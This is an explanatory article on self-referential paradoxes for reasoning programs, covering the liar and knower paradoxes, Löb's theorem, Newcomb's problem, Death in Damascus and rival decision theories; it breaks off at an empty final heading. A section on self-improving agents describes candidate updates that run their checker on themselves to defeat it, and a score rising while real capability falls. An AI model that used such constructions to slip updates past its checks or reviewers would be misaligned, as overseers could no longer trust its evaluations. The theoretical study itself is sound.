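# Self-referential paradoxes for reasoning programs, and how decision theories respond to them

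## How a program comes to reason about itself, and what can go wrong

A self-referential paradox for a reasoning program is a statement or decision problem that refers back to the program that has to deal with it. The program may have to judge a sentence about its own judgements, estimate the probability of its own next output, or pick an option whose value depends on which option it will pick. These problems all descend from the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which historians often credit to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the Megarian school in the 4th century BC. If the sentence is true, then what it states holds, so it is not true. If it is not true, then what it states holds, so it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) defines a paradox this way, as seemingly sound reasoning from apparently true assumptions that ends in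 a contradiction.

In the 1930s logicians turned the liar paradox into theorems about proof, truth and computation, and decision theorists have since found the same pattern in programs that make choices. Some of the resulting problems never produce a contradiction, which arguably makes them worse, because nothing signals that the reasoning has gone wrong.

### Programs that have their own source code

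A program can work with its own complete text without having to contain an endless series of copies inside copies. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any task A that takes two inputs, the text of some program and an ordinary input w, there is a program R that, given w, performs A on R's own text and w. A programmer may therefore write "let r be the source code of this program" as a line in any algorithm. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that the proof takes up two lines of a short note.

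Anyone who follows this English instruction ends up writing out the instruction itself: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* The same words appear once as a command and once as text to copy, so the instruction does not need to contain endless nested copies of itself. The course notes *Recursion Theorem* use an instruction of this form.

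The general proof, as Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, presents it, runs the same way:

1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program. The new program first runs M on M's own text and stores the result as r. Then it performs the task A on r and the ordinary input.
2. Give F its own text as input. The output is some program R, and R's first step is to run F on F's text.
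3. But R is by definition what F outputs on its own text. So r is the source code of R, and R goes on to perform A on itself.

As Fenner points out, R spends the first part of its run computing its own code, rather than having it from the start. This can take little code. He mentions a C program of 80 characters that prints itself.

### Theories, proofs and sentences about themselves

A theory, or formal system, is a set of axioms and rules of inference. A machine must be able to check whether a given string is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A proof is a finite series of such steps, and its last line is a theorem. The most important theory here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms for zero, the "next number" operation, addition and multiplication. It also has induction: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n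 does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express, so it has infinitely many, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is still routine (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

PA is formally about numbers, but numbers can encode any text. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with codes, which PA can describe. So PA contains a formula, the provability predicate, which logicians write □. The sentence □φ means that φ has a proof in the theory. It is easy to confuse φ with □φ, and many of the traps for reasoning programs begin with that confusion. If φ is a claim about prime numbers, □φ is a claim that a certain string of symbols exists, and neither has to imply the other inside the theory.

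The diagonal lemma does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs. Take any property P that the theory can express. The lemma guarantees a sentence ψ for which the theory proves

ψ ↔ P(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. In words, ψ is equivalent to the claim that ψ itself has the property P. To build it, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence that results when one takes formula number n and puts the numeral for n in place of its variable. This is a mechanical operation, so PA can express it. Now consider the formula P(sub(x)) and call its code number b. Put b in for x, and call the resulting sentence ψ. It expresses that the sentence with code sub(b) has property P. And which sentence has the code sub(b)? The one that results from putting b into formula number b, which is ψ. *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* renders the construction in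 plain English, as a sentence about the result of substituting a phrase into itself.

For example, let P be "has no proof in PA". The lemma then gives a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. This is the sentence that the logician Kurt Gödel made famous in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that such a sentence does not strictly refer to itself. It is a statement about numbers that behaves mathematically as if it did.

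Logicians also call this result the fixed-point lemma. Here, a fixed point is broadly a sentence, a probability or a choice that agrees with what follows from adopting it. Programs have fixed points too. Hartley Rogers proved that every mechanical procedure for rewriting programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged, a theorem Fenner derives from Kleene's.

### Consistency, soundness and explosion

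A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because in ordinary logic a contradiction entails every sentence, a principle logicians call explosion. Suppose a theory proves both A and not-A, and let B be any sentence. From A it follows that A or B, and not-A rules out the first alternative, which leaves B. An inconsistent theory therefore proves every sentence in its language, so its proofs don't show which sentences are true.

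A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. A sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction cannot be true (at least on the usual view of truth), but a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. One example uses a program from Fenner's notes that searches through all possible proofs in PA for a proof that the program itself runs forever, and halts if it finds one. If PA proved that the program runs forever, the program would find the proof and halt, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists and the program does run forever, although PA cannot prove it. Adding the axiom "this program halts" to PA then gives a theory that is consistent, because PA cannot prove the opposite, but unsound, because the axiom is false. A program that reasoned from this theory might never meet a contradiction, but it would still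 falsely believe that the search program halts.

### Why the paradox does not burn out the machine

A real program can read the liar sentence without harm, unlike the android in a 1967 episode of the television series *Star Trek*. In that episode, Captain Kirk tells the android that everything a man named Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then says "I am lying", and the android's mind burns out. A text editor treats the sentence as a string of characters like any other. A program can store it, translate it, count its letters, or prove theorems about sentences of its type, as logicians do.

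A program that tries to evaluate the liar sentence need not break either. Let R be a program that obtains its own code, runs that code on its input, and then gives the opposite answer, rejecting if the code accepts and accepting if it rejects. Fenner sets a program much like this as an exercise. R cannot accept, because then it would have to reject, and it cannot reject, because then it would have to accept. Instead it runs forever, starting a copy of itself that starts another copy, and so on. This involves no contradiction, because a computation can also fail to give any answer. A 1951 short story by Gordon R. Dickson comes closer to this than *Star Trek* did. A visitor to a weather station on Venus gives the station's computer a version of the liar. Instead of exploding, the computer commits all its capacity to the puzzle and stops running the station, and the cold sets in. Even this is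 an engineering fault, which a time limit would fix.

Self-reference causes real trouble only when a program derives conclusions about itself, adds them to its premises, and acts on them. A program "believes" a conclusion here if it uses it in this way. Alan Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein argued over a version of this point in 1939, at Wittgenstein's lectures in Cambridge. Wittgenstein had a relaxed attitude to contradictions, and Turing objected that bridges might fall down if people applied a contradictory calculus. Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, takes Wittgenstein to have replied that a fallen bridge would reveal either a mistake in the calculation or a calculus that does not fit what it is meant to model, and that neither fault is special to contradictions. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) disputes that Wittgenstein was denying Turing's prediction. On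 either reading, Wittgenstein was not indifferent to explosion. Matthíasson quotes his remark that if anything may follow from a contradiction, what remains is "a useless thing resembling a calculus".

Turing's worry seems the better guide for a program that acts on its theorems. An engineer who derives both that a bridge will hold and that it will fall stops to look for the error, but a program that doesn't check for contradictions acts on whichever conclusion it reaches first. By explosion, every sentence has a proof from inconsistent axioms, but a program could work from such axioms for a long time without finding a proof of a false conclusion.

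### The ways to fail

Contradiction is only one of the things that can go wrong, and the remedies for the others are quite different. The main kinds of failure are these:

- Contradiction. The program's principles about its own truth, knowledge or proofs let it derive a sentence and its negation, and by explosion everything else.
- No answer. The question has no stable yes or no, and the program searches or simulates forever, like the program that reverses its own verdict.
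- Groundless certainty about its own options. In logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So a program that will not in fact take an option may validly prove that taking it leads to ruin, or to riches, and such a proof contains no information about the option. If the program relies on the proof when choosing, the proof can become the reason that the option goes untaken.
- An unstable choice. As soon as the program settles on an act, the fact that it has settled on it is evidence that another act would be better. If a predictor hides a prize in whichever of two boxes it expects the program to leave, every decision undermines itself.
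- Paralysis or endless delay. A program that refuses to act until it has proved its own reasoning trustworthy may wait for a proof that does not exist. Another may find at every moment an equally good argument for leaving the job until the next.

Self-reference in this list can be self-denying or self-supporting. The liar is self-denying, and it can't consistently be assigned either truth or falsity. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is self-supporting, and it can consistently be assigned either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly points out that the truth-teller is not paradoxical. But it is still odd, because someone who accepts it has no ground for doing so except the acceptance itself.

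Self-support can cause trouble even when it looks harmless. Curry's sentence, "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", does so without using the word "not". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence expresses. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists.

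Programs can also be self-denying or self-supporting. Fenner's program, which looks for a proof that it will run forever and halts if it finds one, is self-denying. A self-supporting version looks for a proof that it will halt, and halts if it finds one. This version does halt, unlike the truth-teller, which could be either true or false. The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it already proves φ. The self-support is harmless here because the program halts, as the proof says it will. It becomes dangerous when the self-supporting sentence is about which of the program's options is worth taking.

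### Two familiar cases and three decision theories

The best-known problem for programs that model one another is endless mutual simulation. Suppose two programs play a game, each has the other's source code, and each decides what to do by running the other. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. The situation is coherent, because an extension of Kleene's theorem, which Fenner traces to the logician Raymond Smullyan, guarantees that there are pairs of programs with full access to their own and each other's code. The programs fail to move because they rely on simulation, and there are ways to reason about a program without running it.

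Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, involves an agent and a very reliable predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one, and the predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both yields $1,000 more, but people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave richer. Each choice is consistent with a correct prediction of it, so each is a fixed point, and no contradiction like the liar paradox arises. The dispute is over what a rational agent should suppose would happen if it chose differently.

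Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take both boxes, because its choice cannot change what the predictor has already done.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. The agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside.

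In logical decision theories, such as updateless and functional decision theory, the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They too recommend taking one box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure as the agent's choice.

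## The liar and the knower: claims about oneself that contradict themselves

The liar sentence is only a curiosity until someone writes down what the word "true" is supposed to mean. The logician Alfred Tarski did this in 1935. He required of any adequate definition of truth that, for every sentence φ,

T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ.

Here T is the predicate "is true". For example, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. Logicians call this principle Schema T. It leads to a contradiction in three lines, even though it seems obvious.

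Take a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves every instance of Schema T. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence λ that is equivalent to the claim that λ is not true. The theory then proves:

1. λ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, by the choice of λ.
2. λ ↔ T⌜λ⌝, by Schema T.
3. T⌜λ⌝ ↔ ¬T⌜λ⌝, from lines 1 and 2.

No claim can have the same truth value as its own negation, so every theory of this kind is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no formula in PA's own language can serve as T for all of PA's sentences. This is Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, although Gödel seems to have proved it first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

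The Gödel sentence G, which is about provability, causes no such contradiction, because PA doesn't prove □φ ↔ φ for every φ. If PA were sound and settled every sentence, it would prove all those equivalences, □ would satisfy Schema T, and the three lines above would give a contradiction. So if PA is sound, it must leave some sentences unsettled, which is a slightly simplified form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

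Despite Tarski's theorem, a program can say a great deal about the meaning of its own language. Kripke (1975) points out in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that a language can do this with restricted definitions of truth. Within classical logic, however, it can't have a single word "true" that works for everything it can express.

### From truth to knowledge

A program that keeps track only of what it knows, and not of what is true, can still face a paradox, even though this seems to ask for less because an agent need not know every truth. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox for knowledge in 1960, and Montague generalised it in 1963.

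Write K⌜φ⌝ for "the agent knows that φ". The paradox needs three premises:

- Factivity: if the agent knows that φ, then φ.
- Known factivity: the agent knows every instance of factivity.
- Closure: if the agent knows φ, and ψ has a proof from φ by logic and arithmetic, then the agent knows ψ.

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D for which D ↔ K⌜¬D⌝. In English, D amounts to "The agent knows that this sentence is false". The derivation goes as follows:

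1. Suppose D. Then, by the choice of D, the agent knows that not-D.
2. By factivity, not-D. This contradicts the supposition, so not-D holds.
3. Apart from logic and arithmetic, this argument used a single instance of factivity, K⌜¬D⌝ → ¬D. Call it E. So not-D has a proof from E.
4. The agent knows E, by known factivity.
5. The agent therefore knows not-D, by closure.
6. But D is equivalent to the agent's knowing not-D, so D holds, which contradicts line 2.

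*Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988) gives a shorter proof of a result much like Montague's. The proof needs only factivity and the rule that whenever the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the agent knows it. Take a sentence S equivalent to "The agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true by factivity, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know S. This is equivalent to S, so the theory has proved S, and by the rule it also proves that the agent knows S, which is a contradiction. Montague was mainly interested in necessity, and the same argument works with "it is necessary that" in place of "the agent knows that".

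Any predicate that satisfies Schema T also satisfies the three premises about knowledge, but the premises don't imply Schema T. So Montague's theorem is stronger than Tarski's, and replacing truth with knowledge isn't enough to avoid the contradiction.

Kaplan and Montague found the knower paradox while working on the surprise examination. A teacher announces that there will be an exam one day next week, and that the class won't know the evening before that it is coming. A student reasons that the exam can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening everyone would know. With Friday ruled out, the same argument rules out Thursday, and so on back to Monday. She concludes that there will be no exam, and is then surprised when the teacher gives it on Wednesday.

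The exam puzzle leads to the knower if the announcement refers to itself: "Either you already know that this announcement is false, or there will be an exam on one of the following days and you won't know the evening before." If we shorten the list of days until none are left, only the first alternative can hold, and the announcement becomes "You already know that this announcement is false", which is D. One can fairly object that real teachers don't make announcements about their own announcements. The one-day version, "There will be an exam tomorrow and you don't know it", is odd even without self-reference, because it may well be true although the class can't know it. The two puzzles are probably related but not the same. In both, someone reasons from the assumption that what she knows is true to a conclusion about what she can know.

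### Which premise to blame

Factivity is hard to give up, because without it K would stand for belief. Closure is easier to doubt, since nobody knows all the consequences of what they know, and no program has time to derive them all. But the paradox uses closure for only one very short proof, so anyone who rejects closure to avoid the paradox has to explain why the agent can't follow that proof.

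The contradiction can arise even if the agent doesn't know not-D until it has finished the proof. Let D be the claim that the agent knows not-D at noon. If the agent first works through the proof at one o'clock, there is no contradiction, because it did not know not-D at noon. But if it works through the proof at eleven and remembers the result, it knows not-D at noon, which makes D true and contradicts what it proved.

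That leaves known factivity. Suppose a program keeps a list of sentences, and let K⌜φ⌝ mean that φ is on the list at some time. Then D is the claim that not-D is on the list at some time. The designer puts every instance of factivity on the list, and the program adds whatever it can prove from the sentences already there. Eventually it adds not-D, so D is true and the list contains a falsehood. The machine has still done nothing contradictory. The error comes from E, "if not-D is on the list, then not-D", a false entry that the designer included to guarantee the list's accuracy.

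Perlis offers a simpler case of the same problem, in which an agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs, it has three, and the new one is false. The belief that it has *at least* two beliefs would have been true. It is therefore useful to ask whether a general belief about one's own beliefs stays true once one adopts it. "Everything on my list is true" does not stay true if the program also draws the consequences.

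### An agent that believes everything

In 1980 Richmond Thomason published a version of the paradox for a program that claims only to have beliefs, some of which may be false. As Perlis sets out the conditions, the program believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and every logically valid sentence. It believes whatever follows by simple inference from its beliefs. If it believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ. And for every φ, it believes "if I believe φ, then φ".

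Let B be equivalent to "The agent does not believe B". The agent can reason that if it believed B, then B would hold, and so it would not believe B. It concludes that it does not believe B. This is equivalent to B, so it concludes B as well. Now it believes B, and by the condition on introspection it believes that it believes B. This contradicts its earlier conclusion that it does not believe B, so by explosion it believes every sentence.

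An outside observer can describe this agent without contradiction, since only the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. The inconsistency still matters to anyone who relies on the agent, because it now has as good a reason for any act as for its opposite. The agent's trust in itself is again the condition to suspect. PA's own provability predicate satisfies the conditions about inference and introspection, but by Löb's theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ. Replacing beliefs with probabilities is not enough to avoid the problem, because the liar paradox has a probabilistic version too.

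### Levels of language

Tarski's own remedy was to split the language into levels. The lowest language, L₀, has no word for truth. The next, L₁, has a predicate for truth in L₀, L₂ has one for truth in L₁ and below, and so on. A sentence can attribute truth or falsity only to sentences on lower levels, so nobody can form the liar sentence. One can divide knowledge in the same way, into knowledge about the world, knowledge about that knowledge, and further levels above.

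This works, but it also rules out a lot of harmless talk. Kripke takes his examples from the Watergate scandal. Suppose Richard Nixon's former counsel John Dean says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false, each meaning to include the other's remark. On Tarski's scheme, each remark would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet an ordinary listener can often work out who is right. If Dean has made at least one true statement about Watergate, then Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, then Dean's remark is true.

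With slightly different remarks, unlucky facts can produce a real paradox. In another of Kripke's examples, a man named Jones makes only one statement about Watergate, which is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and exactly half of Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are false. Whether most of Nixon's assertions are false therefore depends on his remark about Jones, so Jones is right if and only if that remark is false. But the remark is true if and only if Jones is right. Each of the two statements is therefore true if and only if it is false, and neither speaker need be aware of it. Kripke also repeats a story that Bertrand Russell once asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore answered no, and Russell thought this was the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. Russell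 had missed a liar paradox, because if all of Moore's other statements were true, his answer was true if and only if it was false. Kripke concludes that ordinary statements about truth are "risky", and that no test of a sentence's form or meaning will separate the paradoxical ones from the rest.

Levels severely restrict how a program can describe itself. Two programs that check each other's logs could easily end up like Nixon and Dean, with each one's statements needing a higher level than the other's. A program also couldn't state that everything it knows, at every level, is true, because that statement would need a level above all of the program's own levels.

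### Sentences with no truth value

Kripke proposed a single truth predicate that applies to some sentences and leaves others undefined. He builds it in stages, starting with a predicate that is undefined for every sentence. "Snow is white" doesn't contain the word "true", so it already has a truth value, and at the next stage "'Snow is white' is true" gets one too. If a newspaper printed "Snow is white", then "Some sentence in that newspaper is true" also becomes true, and at the following stage so does the claim that this sentence is true. A compound sentence gets a value as soon as enough of its parts have values to determine one. For example, "Snow is white or the liar is true" is true whether or not the liar ever gets a value.

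No stage changes a value that an earlier stage assigned. The process continues through infinitely many stages, and then beyond them, until a stage adds nothing new. That stage is a fixed point, where φ is true exactly when "φ is true" is true. Kripke calls a sentence "grounded" if it has received a value by then. Whether Dean's and Nixon's remarks are grounded depends on the facts. The liar and the truth-teller never get a value. The derivation of the contradiction fails because it needs λ ↔ T⌜λ⌝, an instance of Schema T that has no truth value either.

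The usual objection to truth-value gaps is the strengthened liar: "This sentence is either false or undefined." If it is true, then it is false or undefined. If it is false or undefined, then what it expresses is the case, so it is true. Truth-value gaps therefore seem not to help. Gaifman (1992) accepts that gaps can resolve the ordinary liar and treats the strengthened version as the remaining puzzle.

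The reply is that Kripke's language has no predicate for "undefined", so nobody can form the strengthened liar in it. Saying that the liar is undefined requires a richer language that describes Kripke's. Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us." The reply keeps the theory consistent, but a program that used the theory could establish that the liar has no truth value and then be unable to record this in its own language. Some logicians, notably Graham Priest, prefer to call the liar both true and false. They have to give up explosion, since otherwise the liar would make every sentence true.

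There is also a practical difficulty. Kripke's construction takes the truths of ordinary arithmetic as given from the start, and no program can list those. Perlis therefore uses a rule that a program can apply to the text of a sentence. "φ is true" is equivalent to φ*, where φ* is the result of changing each claim in φ that some sentence is *not true* into the claim that *its negation is true*. For the liar this gives

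T⌜λ⌝ ↔ T⌜¬λ⌝.

So the liar and its negation are either both true or both not true, and no contradiction follows. Perlis reports that this rule is consistent in a broad range of theories. But the program has to accept that "φ" and "φ is true" are not equivalent for some sentences.

### Operators instead of predicates

After Montague, many researchers in artificial intelligence concluded instead that knowledge should be treated as an operator rather than a predicate. A predicate attaches to the *name* of a sentence, as in "'Snow is white' is known to Ann". An operator attaches to the sentence itself and makes a longer one, much as "not" does, as in "Ann knows that snow is white". Standard propositional modal logic treats knowledge this way. It has no names for sentences, so there is no diagonal lemma and no way to form D. The common system S5 is consistent even though it contains factivity,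 closure under simple inference, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem.

A bare operator again limits what a program can express. "Some of my beliefs are false" needs a variable that ranges over sentences, and a bare operator can't be applied to one. Perlis argued that a reasoning program can't do without such sentences. It should also be able to understand a remark like "If you had said 'John is here' instead of 'Mr Smith is here', I would have known who you meant", which is about the result of replacing words in a sentence with others.

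He then proved that operators are no safer once they have this ability. His proof adds an operator Sub(P, Q, A), which is equivalent to the sentence obtained by replacing every A in P except the last with Q. For any sentence P, let N be ¬Sub(P, P, P). Then Sub(N, N, P) is equivalent to the result of replacing every P in N except the last with N. That result is ¬Sub(N, N, P), so Sub(N, N, P) is equivalent to its own negation.

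Perlis derives the knower from S5 plus a weaker version of substitution, based on the rule with φ*. Because this version is consistent by itself, his result answers the objection that the contradiction merely discredits the operator Sub and has nothing to do with knowledge. The philosopher Patrick Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, likewise argues that switching to operators does not by itself escape the paradox. Operators seem to be safe because people normally use them in languages with limited expressive power.

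In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept knowledge as a predicate but applied the principles about it only to "regular" sentences, those produced by translating modal logic into predicate logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principles are then consistent, and Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result to a larger class of sentences in 1998. A program of this kind can formulate D, but it has no general principles about knowing D. The same is true for any harmless sentence outside the chosen class, and if Kripke is right about risky sentences, every such class will exclude some harmless sentences.

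### Giving up a premise about knowledge

The last remedy drops one of the principles but keeps a rich language. In Perlis's theory, the agent believes what it can prove, and it knows a sentence if the sentence is true and the agent believes it, where truth obeys the rule with φ*. Factivity then holds for knowledge but not for belief. Whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves that the agent believes φ, but it no longer always proves that the agent knows φ.

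The loss doesn't affect everyday sentences. If C is "The cat is on the mat", the theory proves that the agent knows "C or not C". But if B is the sentence equivalent to "The agent does not believe B", the theory proves only that the agent believes "B or not B", not that the agent knows it. The agent can also admit that some of its beliefs are false, but it can't give an example because it would drop any belief it recognised as false.

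Perlis himself was not satisfied with this theory because it is what he calls static. In it, "believes" means "can prove from these axioms", and the definition lists the axioms. When an agent learns something new, it gains an axiom, but its word "believes" still refers to what it could prove before.

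## Choices that defeat the prediction of them

A program can prove a claim about itself false by acting as well as by reasoning. Suppose someone builds a predictor, a program that takes the text of any other program and, after a finite time, forecasts whether that program will answer yes or no. A contrary program can then obtain its own source code, run the predictor on it, and give the opposite of the forecast. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists for every predictor. So no predictor that always produces a forecast is right about every program that can run it.

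The contrary program finishes, unlike the program that ran its own code and reversed the result, because the predictor it runs must finish. The prediction is wrong, however. A predictor that is allowed to run forever can avoid the error by doing so on this one program, but then the contrary program never finishes either.

A second predictor can correctly forecast what the contrary program will do by running the first predictor and reversing the result, though another contrary program will defeat the second predictor in turn. The first predictor's owner can also work out what the contrary program will do, but she can't get her predictor to output the correct forecast. The contrary program also needs enough time to get the forecast before it answers. If it has one second to answer and the predictor takes an hour, it won't have a forecast to contradict.

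### An update that is good only if rejected

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply the same construction to programs that improve themselves. An agent proposes a new version of itself, and an automatic checker, such as a suite of tests, accepts or rejects it. They call a checker sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

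The proof uses a simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0 and scores 0 otherwise. Let the present agent be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate update obtains its own code and runs the checker on itself. If the checker accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the checker has accepted a program no better than the present agent. If the checker rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the checker has rejected a real improvement. Therefore, no checker that always halts is both sound and complete. The argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

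As the paper notes, this is close to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which implies that no program can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind. The result about search is more surprising. No searcher can always find an improvement when there is one, even though it needs to find only one, doesn't have to judge every candidate, and may read the code of the program that generates them. For any searcher, there is a generator whose first candidate outputs 0 if the searcher selects it and 1 otherwise, and whose later candidates are all copies of the present agent. If the searcher selects the first candidate, that candidate outputs 0 and is not an improvement; if it does anything else, the first candidate outputs 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

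Randomising doesn't solve the problem, even though a candidate can't know how the checker's coins will land. Suppose a checker tosses coins, always halts, and is wrong about any given candidate with probability at most 1/3. Because it halts however the coins land, there are only finitely many sequences of tosses to consider, and an ordinary program can go through them all and calculate the exact probability that the checker accepts. A new checker that accepts whenever this probability is at least 1/2 would toss no coins and would be both sound and complete, which is impossible. Hiding the checker's code makes a bad candidate harder to construct, but one still exists.

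A checker can easily be sound but not complete by rejecting everything, or complete but not sound by accepting everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected utility. Moser and colleagues point out that such a checker is sound if its proof system is sound, but misses infinitely many real improvements.

Both guarantees hold again if the list of candidates is finite and the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. The checker can then run every candidate up to the limit. Running them all takes longer than the limit, so a candidate that runs the checker can't finish in time and scores 0.

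A checker with a time limit counts only the tasks an agent solves within that limit, so an agent's score can rise while the number of tasks it can solve falls. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, all too slowly for the limit, so its score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another of the slow ones. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks instead of ten. This can happen without any candidate outwitting the checker, and it seems a more likely problem in practice than a contrary candidate, which does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The impossibility theorems also don't cover checkers that consult a human, who is not a program in the relevant sense. But a human reviewer is a safeguard only to the extent that candidates can't predict the reviewer.

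### Death in Damascus

An agent can also defeat a prediction unintentionally, by looking for the best outcome. The standard example comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they would meet in Aleppo. The web note *Death in Damascus* traces the tale to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, by way of John O'Hara's novel *Appointment in Samarra*.

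To turn the story into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book. He fills it in weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is actually in. The man knows all this. Let his life be worth 100 to him, let the trip to Aleppo cost 1, and let the predictions be 99% reliable. The outcomes are then worth:

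| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 99 | −1 |

CDT treats Death's location as fixed, because nothing the man does now can change the book. Let *q* be his credence, or degree of belief, that Death waits in Aleppo. Staying is worth 100*q*, and going is worth 99(1 − *q*) − *q*, which is 99 − 100*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.495, so he should stay if *q* is higher and go if it is lower.

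But his decision changes *q*. If he decides to stay, he becomes 99% sure that Death waits in Damascus, so *q* falls to 0.01. Staying is then worth 1 and going is worth 98. If he therefore decides to go, *q* rises to 0.99, so going is worth 0 and staying is worth 99. Under CDT, whichever option he decides on, he should then switch to the other.

EDT avoids this difficulty. Conditional on staying, the man has a 1% chance of survival, which is worth 1. Conditional on going, he has the same chance but also pays for the trip, which leaves 0. So he stays. He also stays under functional decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that an agent shouldn't imagine its decision changing while a competent prediction of that decision stays the same. If Death predicts by modelling how the man reasons, then on this view the man's options are the same two that EDT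 compares.

### Looking for a choice that survives being made

Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983 that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines an act as ratifiable if CDT still recommends it under the beliefs the agent would have on learning that it will choose that act. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. In Damascus, neither act is, so a rule that allows only ratifiable acts leaves the agent with no permitted choice.

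Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed a less strict idea, in which deliberation is gradual. The man starts with some probability *r* that he will go to Aleppo. Given the reliability of the predictions, his credence that Death waits there is 0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.3, this comes to 0.304, so staying is worth 30.4 and going 68.6, and he raises *r*. If *r* is 0.7, staying is worth 69.6 and going 29.4, and he lowers it. Neither act is a fixed point, but with small enough adjustments he reaches one at an *r* of about 0.495, where both options are worth 49.5 and he has no reason to change *r*.

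Arntzenius lets deliberation end there in a mixed decision, with some probability of each act. On Joyce's view the man may pick either city, because they are equally good on all the evidence he can have before choosing. The objection is that he will regret his pick. As soon as he has made it, he is 99% sure that Death is waiting in that city, and he could have foreseen this. He calculates that he has about an even chance of surviving in either city, while anyone watching him would give him one chance in a hundred. Joyce can reply that evidence the man gets after choosing can't count against the choice, but that seems a weak defence when he already knows what the evidence will be.

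The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who accepts CDT, thinks that when no act is ratifiable, one should be in a stable state of indecision. He notes that some problems have neither, and he isn't sure what to say about them.

### Tossing a coin

If the man could toss a coin that Death can't predict, he would survive half the time. He would also pay for the trip half the time, so tossing the coin is worth 49.5, while staying is worth 1. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to 48.5 for the coin.

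Arif Ahmed argued in *Dicing with Death* (2014) that a CDT agent wouldn't pay a penny for the coin. For any *q*, the coin is worth the average of 100*q* and 99 − 100*q*, which is always 49.5. The better of the two acts is worth at least that average, so under CDT the coin never beats choosing the better city, and it is worse if it costs anything. Yet someone hiding from an excellent predictor should surely want to be unpredictable. A causal decision theorist can answer that Death is already in one city or the other, and that no coin makes either city safer. This is true, but it doesn't explain why those who buy the coin survive fifty times as often as those who don't.

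A program also can't always flip a coin. A deterministic program has no randomness of its own, and anyone with its source code and inputs can run it in advance. Even if a program has a source of random numbers, a predictor might foresee that it will use them and penalize it for doing so. A later section describes oracles that answer at random to avoid this type of contradiction, but they have to be part of the set-up from the start.

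### Staying put

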